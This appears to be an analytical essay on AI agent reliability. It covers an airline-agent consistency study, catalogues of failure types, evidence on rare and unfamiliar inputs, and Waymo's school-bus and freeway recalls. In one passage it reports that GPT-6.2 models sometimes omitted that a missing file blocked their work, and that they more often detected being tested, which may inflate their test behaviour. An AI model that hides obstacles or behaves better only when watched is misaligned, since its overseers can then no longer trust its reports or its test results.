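A test this small also can't measure rare failures well. An agent with no violations in 78 independent runs could still have a true violation rate of nearly 4%. To show 99.9% reliability, the airline would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. American aviation regulators aim for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, so the comparison with aviation that inspired the study applies, for now, only to methods.

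### Labels and causes

Other researchers have tried to list the ways language models fail. *ErrorAtlas* (2026), by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, sorts the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 types. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) discuss it alongside several similar catalogues and note that each has few types, a handful of which cover most of the failures. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, two types covered 86% of the failures of 14 models.

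One of those two types is AssertionError, which here means that the program ran but failed a test because its answer was wrong. Any programming model that makes mistakes will have failures of this type, so seeing it again is no evidence of a recurring cause. A list of 17 types covering everything from arithmetic to formatting has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Researchers choose how broad to make the types, and if they are broad enough, two generations of models could fail for entirely different reasons and still show the same types of failure.

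Arbuzov and colleagues separate failures from the labels that researchers give them, and both from the underlying causes, which nobody observes directly. They also count fixes separately, and these can help test whether a label corresponds to anything real. If one fix removes most of the failures with a given label and leaves the rest alone, those failures probably had something in common. Arithmetic passes this test, since letting a model run a calculating program removes most arithmetic errors. The same program also helps with dates, counting and unit conversions. A catalogue might list these as separate types of failure, so labels can evidently be too narrow as well as too broad.

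The study did not test the cause of wrong refunds in this way. Rabanser and colleagues attribute them to the difficulty of exact calculation, which is plausible, but the violation also covers refunds larger than the fare and credits of the wrong value. An agent could make either mistake with correct arithmetic if it misread the fare rules or accepted a passenger's lie. The calculating program proposed earlier for the airline would prevent only the wrong refunds caused by arithmetic errors.

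Arbuzov and colleagues think the list of failure types should be finite for a single business like the airline, where requests, tools and rules stay much the same, but that new types may never stop appearing in AI in general. They also expect diminishing returns from examining more failures, because they assume that the number of known types grows with the logarithm of the number of failures examined. At their assumed rate, finding five more types takes about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many. They calibrated this curve on the final counts of a few existing catalogues, and nobody has yet tracked how the count grows within one business.

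### What the reliability score leaves open

The main finding depends on how the team combined its measures. On GAIA, an agent that got only 26% of the questions right has an overall reliability of 0.82, and GPT-5.5, which got 63% right, has 0.79 on Princeton's *Agent* page. A third of each agent's reliability score is for consistency, and two thirds of that third depends on taking similar steps and using similar amounts of time and money. An auditor might care about the order in which an agent looked up a booking, but most passengers wouldn't. The team accepts that other weightings are reasonable and suggests that users pick the measures that matter for their own work.

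Two benchmarks are also a narrow sample, and the team ran each with a single scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and passes it the results. They tried to remove randomness from the models' word choice, but reasoning models don't have a setting for this, so some newer models had a source of variation that the older ones lacked. This would make progress in consistency look smaller than it was.

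The team's audit of the GAIA scaffold showed that agents could read the answers in a file or look them up on websites that host copies of the benchmark. Agents had also failed every question with a spreadsheet attached because a software component was missing. The final version corrects these problems. Without the audit, readers might have mistaken the spreadsheet failures for a limitation that no model could overcome.

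### Failures that shrank within months

A failure that looks persistent can disappear within months, as happened with ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles in which the player has to work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of the puzzles, while the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

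The difference between 70.3% and 100% came from changing what surrounds the model, so nearly a third of the possible score depended on the setup. This matters for the Princeton study too, because an agent that looks inconsistent in one scaffold might do much better in another, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. However, ARC-AGI-3 scores measure how well a model can do at its best on puzzles with a definite solution, not whether it would handle a passenger's request the same way twice.

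Progress can also be uneven within a single release. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) compares the two new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Results were similar on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they were more likely to omit that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. At the airline, an agent with this fault might answer a baggage question without mentioning that it couldn't open the current policy.

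Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, made these omissions much rarer. They cost almost nothing compared with a larger training run, which counts against the argument's unstated assumption that nobody will find a cheaper fix. The fall in improper actions may overstate the improvement, because GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and a model that detects a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

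### Flat, falling and too new to judge

Two failures stayed roughly flat over the two years to May 2026, the date of the newest model on Princeton's dashboard. Agents still succeed and fail at the same request for no visible reason, and they still can't tell which of their GAIA answers are wrong. The dashboard doesn't include any of the systems that did well on ARC-AGI-3 in November. Overconfidence and rule-breaking fell sharply over the same period, though rule-breaking has not clearly fallen since December 2025. ARC-AGI-3 results went from near-total failure to a perfect score in a fraction of that time.

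For most other failures there is no trend to read yet. Arachne Mag lists ten recent benchmarks, some of which count how often a model gets a task right on every one of several attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 37% of single attempts at simulated banking requests and on all four attempts about 21% of the time. If each request had the same 37% chance of success on every attempt, four in a row would happen only 2% of the time, so the model must have handled some requests dependably and failed on others just as dependably. TaxBench, a test of real tax work, looks quite different. GPT-5.5 Pro got 78% right on single attempts and 29% right five times running, exactly what one would expect if every task were equally likely to go wrong. (It is also what one would get by calculating the second figure from the first, so it may not be a separate measurement.)

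The bank could have staff handle the cases its agent regularly gets wrong, as with the airline's gift-card refunds, but the tax firm would have to check everything. Either situation might improve with the next generation of models, but the essay gives only one leading score for each test. Arachne Mag expects the unreliability to last, but acknowledges that there is even less evidence about how reliability grows with compute than about how capability does. The tests of omitted obstacles compare only two generations of models, and the security startup Gray Swan only began publicly tracking how often agents cheat on tasks in December 2026.

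## Rare and unfamiliar inputs

Training lowers a model's average error over all its training data, so each kind of request affects the result in proportion to how often it appears. Suppose the airline trains its agent on a million past conversations, of which 20,000 are about changing seats and two are about travelling with a beehive. Getting four more seat changes right improves the average twice as much as getting both beehives right. The model can learn both, and a larger model has more room to do so, but training does very little to teach it about beehives. If no conversation mentions a beehive, training teaches it nothing about them directly, and the agent has to rely on what it learned from conversations about cellos, live animals and dangerous goods.

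### Rare cases and new kinds of case

Now suppose the airline starts selling ferry tickets in June. Questions about rough seas are a new kind of case, because no earlier conversation contains one. The airline can eventually find more questions about beehives, which are merely rare, by searching more of its old conversations. To cover ferry questions, it has to wait for data from the new service, write some examples itself, or give the agent the ferry rules to look up.

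Researchers call any difference between the inputs in a system's training and those it meets in use a distribution shift. The ferry is one example. A change in how common the familiar requests are is another. If volcanic ash closes half of Europe's airports, a request that used to turn up once a month may fill the whole day, and an agent that is right 99% of the time on average could fail on most of that day's passengers without having got any worse. (Makers of driverless cars have the same trouble with odd objects in the road.)

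### What each further batch covers

Rare requests are hard to cover even if no new kinds ever appear. Suppose ten kinds of request, including seat changes, make up a fifth of the 1,000 requests the airline receives each day. Another 100 kinds make up the second fifth, 1,000 the third, 10,000 the fourth, and 100,000 kinds, including requests about beehives, the last. Any one kind in the last group turns up about once every 500 days, but together they account for 200 requests a day.

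If a kind makes up a share *p* of all requests, the chance that it is missing from *n* randomly chosen examples is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*). Adding this up over all 111,110 kinds gives the following.

| Examples already collected | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds in the next 1,000 examples | 676 | 554 | 382 | 190 | 27 |
| Chance that the next request is of a kind not yet seen | 100% | 59% | 39% | 19% | 3% |

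Adding 9,000 conversations to the first 1,000 lowers the share of unseen requests by 20 percentage points. Lowering it by another 20 points takes 90,000 more. The share falls to 3% at the end only because this invented list stops at 111,110 kinds of request. With another million kinds, the share would still be well above 3%, and each further reduction would again take ten times as much data as the last.

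The example overstates failures by assuming that the agent fails on every kind it hasn't seen, when it may work out how to handle a beehive from what it learned about cellos. It also assumes that one example is enough, which is optimistic because models often fail to retain facts they have seen only once. Finally, it assumes that the airline collects conversations at random. Staff who know that beehives are a weak spot can write fifty examples in an afternoon, much faster than waiting for fifty passengers with beehives, but they can't do this for gaps they don't know about.

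### Rare concepts in image models

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured this effect in image models from a few years ago. "Zero-shot" means recognising something without training aimed at that task. The team took 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests and counted how often each appeared in five large collections of captioned pictures. They counted a picture only if its caption mentioned the concept and an automatic tagger also detected it in the image. They then checked how well 34 models handled each concept. Ten of the models matched pictures to text, and 24 generated pictures from text.

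Performance rose linearly as a concept's frequency in the training data grew exponentially. If going from 100 pictures of a bird to 1,000 adds ten points of accuracy, then adding another ten points requires going to 10,000. Removing the 50 million training pictures that most resembled the test pictures did not eliminate this pattern, and it also appeared in models trained entirely on artificial images.

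More than two thirds of the concepts were almost absent from the training collections, and concepts that were rare in one collection tended to be rare in the others. Collecting another few hundred million pictures from the web would therefore mostly have added more pictures of common concepts. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty models scored lower on it than on ImageNet, the standard test of everyday objects, by up to 20 points.

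Part of that difference may not be due to frequency, since a wormsnake looks much like other small brown snakes and would be hard to identify however many pictures a model had trained on. The gap also narrowed as models improved. Among the larger models, scores on the rare concepts rose by about 1.6 points for each point gained on ImageNet. Models still did much worse on rare concepts than on common ones, but nothing in the results suggests that progress on the rare ones had stopped.

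### Familiar and unfamiliar accuracy rise together

An airline can't test its agent on requests that nobody has made yet, so it would help to know whether success on familiar requests predicts success on unfamiliar ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied this question using more than 3,000 trained image models. They tested each model once on pictures like those in its training data and once on pictures that differed in some way. Some of the differing pictures came from new collections made by nearly the same method as the original. Others were satellite photographs from later years, or wildlife photographs from cameras in new places.

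In most cases the two accuracies fell almost exactly on a line:

Φ⁻¹(unfamiliar accuracy) = *a* + *b* × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy)

Φ⁻¹ rescales a percentage using the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the two sets of pictures, but hardly at all on the model. Old statistical methods and modern neural networks lay on the same line. For the satellite photographs, the line accounted for 98% of the variation between models.

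That favors scaling, because whatever raises accuracy on ordinary pictures also raises it on unfamiliar ones, without anyone having to predict what those will look like. But the line sits below equality, meaning that models are less accurate on the unfamiliar pictures. When Miller and colleagues trained models on anything from 1% to 80% of one training set, more data raised both accuracies but didn't shift the line. People do about equally well on the original pictures and the fresh collections, so the fresh ones weren't simply harder to make out.

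To see what such a line would do to the airline, suppose *b* is 1 and *a* is −0.5.

| Failures per 1,000 familiar requests | 100 | 10 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 1,000 unfamiliar requests | 217 | 34 | 5 |

Both failure rates fall towards zero, so this kind of gap is not an error floor. But the rate on unfamiliar requests falls more slowly, going from about twice the rate on familiar requests to about five times. As the agent improves, an airline that tests it only on familiar requests will underestimate its failure rate on the day of the ash cloud by a larger factor.

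For some shifts, there is no linear relationship between accuracy on familiar inputs and accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Miller's team also tested models that look for tumours in tissue slides. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new one. The new hospital could not have used the familiar-hospital scores to tell which of these models would work on its own slides.

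Different data can sometimes lift a model above the line when more of the same data can't. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) studied this advantage, called effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data minus the accuracy the line predicts. They took models trained on large general collections of pictures and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on a narrower set. Partway through fine-tuning, the models were clearly above the line, more so if the general collection was larger and more varied. They also got right about 10% of the pictures that every other model had got wrong. By the end, the advantage had usually shrunk, and in some tests it had disappeared. This loss is easy to miss because accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures kept rising throughout. An airline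 that fine-tunes a general model on its own past conversations might see the same loss.

A single test also probably cannot show that a model is robust, because a model that handles one kind of unfamiliar input may fail on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested two families of language models on several unfamiliar datasets throughout fine-tuning. After they controlled for accuracy on familiar data, better performance on one unfamiliar dataset went with better performance on another in some models, but with worse performance in others.

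### Models that learned two tricks with letters

The most damaging evidence against language models comes from *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025). Chain-of-thought reasoning is writing out intermediate steps before giving an answer. In ordinary tests, nobody can be sure whether a model has worked out a problem or seen a similar one before, because its training data is secret or too large to check. The team avoided this problem by training models from scratch on an artificial task for which they had written every example.

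The task used two operations on short strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so GATE becomes TNGR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which gives ATEG. Each problem required a combination of operations, with the steps written out.

The models were right every time on combinations of operations they had seen in training. When training covered every pair of operations except moving the first letter to the end twice, they got that pair completely right 0.01% of the time. Their written steps were correct, but their final answers were wrong. Models that had learned two operations in one order and were asked for the opposite order always gave the right answer, but their written steps were always wrong. The order doesn't affect the result here, so they could apparently repeat the steps they knew and still reach the right string.

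Models also failed when the length or format changed. Those trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often by adding or dropping letters until there were four again. Inserting a stray symbol into the question lowered accuracy more than deleting or replacing a symbol. Size didn't help much. Zhao and colleagues saw similar patterns in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and in two existing models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on the task.

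However, models quickly learned the missing combination after further training in which roughly 0.015% of the examples showed it. This suggests that the failure came from a gap in the training data rather than a limit on what the models could learn. Such a gap would persist until someone noticed it and added a few examples.

### Why the same kind of test can come out differently

In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) ran a similar experiment and got far better results. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an existing model with 4 billion parameters, on chains of three operations and then tested it on longer ones.

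| Operations in the test problem | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with written steps | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| Correct without written steps | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |

The model could also combine operations it had never seen combined. When one of the five operations appeared in training only by itself, accuracy on nine-step problems was between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation. Errors grew with problem length, so the skill carried over imperfectly, but the decline was far smaller than a fall from 100% to 0.01%.

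There are several possible reasons for the difference. Qwen3-4B had already learned from a huge amount of ordinary text, though so had the two existing models that Zhao's team fine-tuned. Liang and colleagues used five operations in many orders, while Zhao's main experiments used two operations in a few orders. Liang's team also had the model restate the current string and the remaining operations at every step. When they removed that information, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%. Their mathematical analysis suggests that restating might help because a long unfamiliar problem becomes a series of short familiar ones if each step contains everything needed for the next. This does not hold when the steps themselves are unfamiliar, because each unfamiliar step adds its own error.

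Variety in the training data probably matters a good deal. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models from scratch to continue simple patterns. Shown "cat dog dog" and then "sun sea", the model should answer "sea". In the hardest version, half the training words appeared only in the first role, like "cat", and half only in the second, like "dog", and the test swapped them. Models with a vocabulary of 100 words had learned which word went where and failed the test, while models with much larger vocabularies passed it.

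Li and Webb also altered the models' internal signal for a word's role and counted how often the answer switched to match. In models trained on 100 words, the answer switched 5% of the time with two rules and 95% of the time with ten, so the more varied training had produced something much closer to a general rule. The design of the network made surprisingly little difference. With a small vocabulary, training for much longer eventually produced the rule as well.

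Zhao's model saw only two operations in three arrangements during training. It could do well by memorising those arrangements, so training did little to make it learn how operations combine in general. The experiment shows the effect of narrow training, but leading models are trained on broad data. The airline's fine-tuning data might be narrow, though.

### How far this carries to the models of 2026

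Later results are hard to reconcile with the strong reading of Zhao's paper, that models only reproduce patterns from their training data. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with no existing proof to copy, and scores rose quickly in 2026 on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, which require a player to work out unfamiliar rules. A weaker reading, that models do worse the further a task is from anything in their training, may well still be true. It is difficult to test on leading models because the companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot establish how unfamiliar a request is. Zhao's team acknowledges this, and also that strings of letters lack most of the richness of ordinary language.

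One way around the secrecy is to make the model write in an unfamiliar way. Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, let a model answer a question normally, then had it answer again with its most probable choice blocked at the start of almost every word. The model has to word its answer differently, as in the party game Taboo, while still reasoning correctly. The score is the share it still gets right of the questions it got right the first time. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 family of models on school mathematics problems.

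| Parameters | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 8% | 59% | 39% |
| After post-training | 6% | 48% | 93% | 85% |

Robustness generally rose with model size, and post-training raised it much further, but both gains were uneven. The base model with 7 billion parameters did worse than one with 3 billion, which scored 23%, and the largest base model did worse than the one less than half its size. Post-training barely improved Meta's Llama 3.1 at 8 billion parameters (from 14% to 16%) but improved it greatly at 70 billion. The tests of the largest models used only 100 questions each, so the difference between 93% and 85% could easily be chance.

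Models of every size failed almost completely at writing computer programs under the same restriction, but this reflects programming languages more than models, since a program has no synonym for "return". The test also differs from the airline's problem. It measures how well a model recovers when pushed into unusual wording of its own, whereas a passenger with a beehive makes an unusual request in ordinary words. Kamijo and colleagues tested only freely downloadable models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the results indicate a trend but don't measure how the leading systems perform.

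### How many kinds of failure are there?

Arbuzov and colleagues argue that nobody can finish fixing AI in general, but that a single business might be able to finish fixing its own agent. The general argument assumes that open-ended use keeps producing failures that existing fixes can't handle, even when those fixes handle every failure so far. If that is true, no finite set of fixes can cover every failure.

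The conclusion nearly restates the assumption, and the team acknowledges that it has not proved that open-ended use behaves this way. The argument is also based on the number of failure types, regardless of how often each occurs. All the unfixed types together might affect one request in a million, too few to matter to most airlines. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect an error floor of any particular size.

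The more hopeful half concerns what the team calls a patch, a deployment whose requests, users, tools, rules and standards stay fixed for some period. The list of failure types in a patch should therefore be finite. As a rough planning rule, the team estimates that fixing the *m* most common of *C* types removes a share of failures equal to ln *m* / ln *C*. With the 17 types in ErrorAtlas, fixing the five most common would remove 57% of failures, and fixing the ten most common would remove 81%.

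Some fixes work just as well on unfamiliar requests as on familiar ones. Software that blocks any output in the wrong format eliminates format errors, whatever the passenger asks. In one set of tests, it did so for models that had got the format wrong up to 82% of the time. The team found no adequate fix for four of the 17 types. In all four, the model makes a mistake in deciding what to do, such as misreading what the user wanted.

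A business can only fix the types it has found, and for the pace of discovery Arbuzov and colleagues propose this limit:

types found ≤ *A* + *σ* ln *T*

*T* is the number of failures the business has examined, *A* is a constant, and *σ* sets how fast new types turn up. The estimate of 15 times as many failures uses an *A* of zero and a *σ* calculated from ErrorAtlas, where roughly 10,000 failures yielded 17 types. Since ln 10,000 is 9.2, *σ* is 17 / 9.2, or about 1.85. Finding five more types then multiplies *T* by e^(5/1.85), or about 15. At 100 failures a day, the airline would collect its first 10,000 in about three months and would need four years to reach 150,000. Each successful fix would lengthen that time by leaving fewer failures to learn from.

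The team postulated the logarithm in the formula and has not tested it directly. The estimate is also very sensitive to the choices behind it. *σ* is as low as 0.87 in their other catalogues, and at that value finding five more types takes more than 300 times as many failures. The formula is an upper limit, so the multiples hold only if discovery runs close to it.

The team also considers a rival formula, Heaps' law, which describes how the number of different words grows as a text gets longer. Applied to failures, it makes the number of types grow as a power of *T*, with an exponent that the team very roughly estimates at 0.24 to 0.32. Going from 17 types to 22 would then take only two to three times as many failures, and the airline would reach 22 in less than a year. Existing data aren't enough to tell which formula is right. Both formulas also assume that the airline's business doesn't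 change. Once it starts selling ferry tickets, it may see types of failure that aren't on its old list.

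## Driverless cars and repeated software recalls

Developers have worked on rare and unfamiliar inputs for much longer in driving than in customer service. Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In his interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he dates the first demonstrations of self-driving cars to the 1980s and recalls a practically perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of Waymo's early cars in about 2014. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, now runs thousands of taxis with nobody at the wheel. By Waymo's own figures, they crash far less than human drivers do, but it has recalled their software at least five times since December 2025, twice because cars drove into closed parts of freeways.

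### The curse of rarity

Most miles are uneventful, and a car learns little from them about avoiding a crash. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, call this the curse of rarity and work out what it does to training. Each training step averages the corrections that a batch of examples suggests. Suppose that only a share *ρ* of the examples, the crashes and near misses, has any bearing on safety. The corrections from ordinary driving cancel out on average, but in any one batch they don't cancel exactly, and what remains is noise:

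variance using every example ≥ (1/*ρ*) × variance counting only the dangerous ones

If one example in a million is dangerous, learning from all examples takes at least a million times as many examples as learning from the dangerous ones alone to get an equally precise correction. This result assumes that ordinary examples produce corrections about as large as dangerous ones do, which is most plausible early in training. Once a car drives well on quiet roads, the corrections from ordinary examples presumably shrink and add less noise.

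The obvious remedy is to train mainly on dangerous moments, but someone has to identify them first. Liu and Feng say crashes alone are not enough, because the car also needs examples of crashes it narrowly avoided. Even in a recording of a crash, much of the driving beforehand may have been safe.

Rarity makes testing slow as well. Human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. If a car had exactly that death rate, the chance of its driving *m* miles without a death would be e^(−*m*/100,000,000). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, a company needs enough death-free miles to bring this chance down to 5%:

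*m* = 100,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 300 million miles

To show that driverless cars are at least as safe as human drivers, a fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need 1,000 days to cover 300 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles. Even if the cars were twice as safe as human drivers, they would have only a 22% chance of driving the first 300 million miles without a death. Showing that they are ten times as safe would take the same fleet 27 years.

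Strictly speaking, those miles are evidence only about the software that drove them. A company that updates its cars every few weeks has to assume each new version is at least as safe as the last. In August 2025, Waymo released a version with a new fault.

### The march of nines

Karpathy attributes the decades of work to what he calls a march of nines, in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time has reached only the first nine. He thinks his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years, but he isn't sure which. His account is therefore an engineer's rule of thumb rather than a measurement.

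Karpathy's rule sounds much more hopeful than a power law. Three more nines take three times the work of one under his rule, but ten billion times the data under the airline's formula, with its exponent of 0.3. The rule is about work rather than data, so the two can both be true if resources grow exponentially. If data and compute together became twelve times as effective every year, the pace Ord cited for leading language models, each nine would take about three years under the airline's formula. Neither account has an error floor, but once that growth stops, a power law would make each nine take far longer than the last, whereas on Karpathy's account a team of the same size would keep delivering them at the same pace.

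Karpathy describes much of the work as patching "pockets of behavior" that only show up in the real world. Waymo's recalls show this patching in unusual detail because American law requires the company to explain each one to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

### The school buses

Drivers in Texas have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and stay stopped. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why its cars sometimes didn't. The cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how they predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car past the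 stop arm to clear the road.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The formal recall followed on 10 December, when no cars still needed the update. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

The violations continued. Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, wrote to Waymo on 20 November that its cars had illegally passed 19 school buses since term began, five of them after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that it had updated the software. Some of those five cars may still have been running the old version, but that can't explain the later violations. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a four-hour test in early December, for which the district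 lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers. Two or three more violations followed the test, and the total had reached 24 by the middle of January.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account of one of the January cases, says a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the morning of 12 January. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Karpathy had warned that driverless cars depend on people more than they appear to, and that companies have moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them".

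In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. That alone doesn't show that the fix failed, because the incidents were counted over only about two months before the update and most of a year after it. For example, if the cars passed 20 buses in the eight weeks before the fix and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it, most incidents would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen from 2.5 to 1.

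Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the totals confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If that is right, it suggests the fault lasted a few months after the first fix and then became much rarer. But Waymo's statement wouldn't reflect passes that nobody recorded or ticketed.

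### Closed freeways and police officers

Freeways were a new setting for Waymo's service, which began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to EVwire. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones on 11 and 19 April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving there, but seven more incidents followed in San Francisco in May, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Waymo then took its cars off freeways altogether and in June recalled 3,871 of them while it was still developing a fix.

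In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get around police who were slowing the traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide soon afterwards.

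The recalls that followed in late November covered 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet, though one press report puts the number at 3,871, the same number as in June. The first recall was for the closed lanes, and its remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. Like sending the airline's gift-card refunds to a human, this removes the failures without making the system any better at the task. Waymo had done something similar in May, when it restricted its cars after finding that they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

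The second November recall was for cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had already fixed with an update. Patel had suggested to Karpathy that newer AI would handle a nearly identical case without special training, since a model with some common sense would respond correctly when a person waved at it from the road. Karpathy doubted that such general understanding comes automatically. The recall somewhat supports his doubt, although it concerns Waymo's software and not the large language and image models that Patel had in mind.

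### Fewer crashes, same fault

Waymo's latest figure, which Rivers cites, is 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Around the time of the school-bus recall, its figures were 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo produced all of these numbers, and they depend on which human drivers and roads it chose for comparison. Even so, it would be hard to produce a difference this large just by choosing a favourable benchmark.

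The crash record and the recalls are consistent, because the overall crash rate can improve year after year while a fault that rarely causes crashes persists or even grows. Over a distance in which human drivers would have 100 serious crashes, Waymo's cars would have 5, according to its latest figure. If the cars also passed 50 stopped school buses over that distance, and one such pass in 1,000 hit a child, the fault would add 0.05 crashes, for a total of 5.05. If the fault became twice as common, the total would be 5.10, and Waymo could still report 95% fewer serious crashes than humans.

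The same arithmetic explains why a regulator should care about passes in which nobody gets hurt. If the fleet covered that distance once a year, the fault would cause a car to hit a child about once in 20 years. NHTSA would learn almost nothing from injuries that rare, but it could study 50 violations a year.

Waymo has answered questions about the buses by pointing to its overall record. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a good average does not excuse repeatedly putting children in avoidable danger. He has a point, since the company could have kept its cars away from school buses at the start and end of the school day, as the district asked, without losing any of the benefit elsewhere.

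An Austin school official, Pickford, complained to The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair, because it treats thousands of cars as one driver. Cameras on Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, and Waymo's 24 are a tiny part of that. These counts can't show whether Waymo's cars are better or worse than people, because they don't include how many stopped buses each group meets. But Pickford has an important point, because all the cars share their software. Unlike one careless driver's habits, a fault in that software can turn up anywhere in the fleet until Waymo corrects it, though a good correction spreads just as widely.

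### Which explanation fits the school buses?

A badly specified goal best fits the original fault. Waymo's cars put getting out of the way above staying stopped, and the November update reversed that order. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026) quotes a similar explanation from the regulator's notice about the June freeway recall: the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Still, the rule about priority vehicles had done no known harm around school buses before August 2025. A change in the cars' predictions exposed it, so better predictions might also have prevented the fault.

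Unfamiliar inputs explain the closed freeways better than they explain the school buses. School buses are common, and in the fault Waymo described, the car had recognised the bus well enough to stop. Some buses may still have been hard for the cars to interpret. Waymo collected data on their light patterns in December, and the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that some cars had not stopped at all, which doesn't match the fault in the recall report. Any passes before the August release would also suggest a second cause. Education Week (2026) reports nine passes in Atlanta since May 2025, but they support a second cause only if some happened before that release.

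The immediate failure on 12 January was in oversight, because the car asked a remote worker for help and got a wrong answer. Missing information, in the strict sense, explains that case poorly, since the bus had its lights flashing and both stop arms out. However, the remote worker may not have been able to see them clearly, and investigators haven't yet settled on a cause. Oversight had also fallen short in August, when Waymo's checks let the new release through.

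Task length seems the least likely explanation, since a car waits only a minute or so for a stopped bus. It is still possible, because a waiting car has to keep deciding not to move. If it made 300 such decisions with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error each time, it would wrongly set off at about 3% of stops. That assumes the errors are independent, which is doubtful when the scene in front of the car hardly changes.

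The school-bus fault appeared with a software update, so it was a new mistake, and diminishing returns don't explain how it began. They might explain why it lasted, if each round of fixes removed one cause and left rarer ones behind. To find out, NHTSA would need to know, for every school-bus pass since 17 November 2025, which software the car was running, whether it stopped first and whether a remote worker told it to go. If most of the later cases look like the one on 12 January, Waymo fixed its August mistake and something else is now going wrong. If the cars stopped and then set off again on their own to get out of the bus's way, the fix didn't work.

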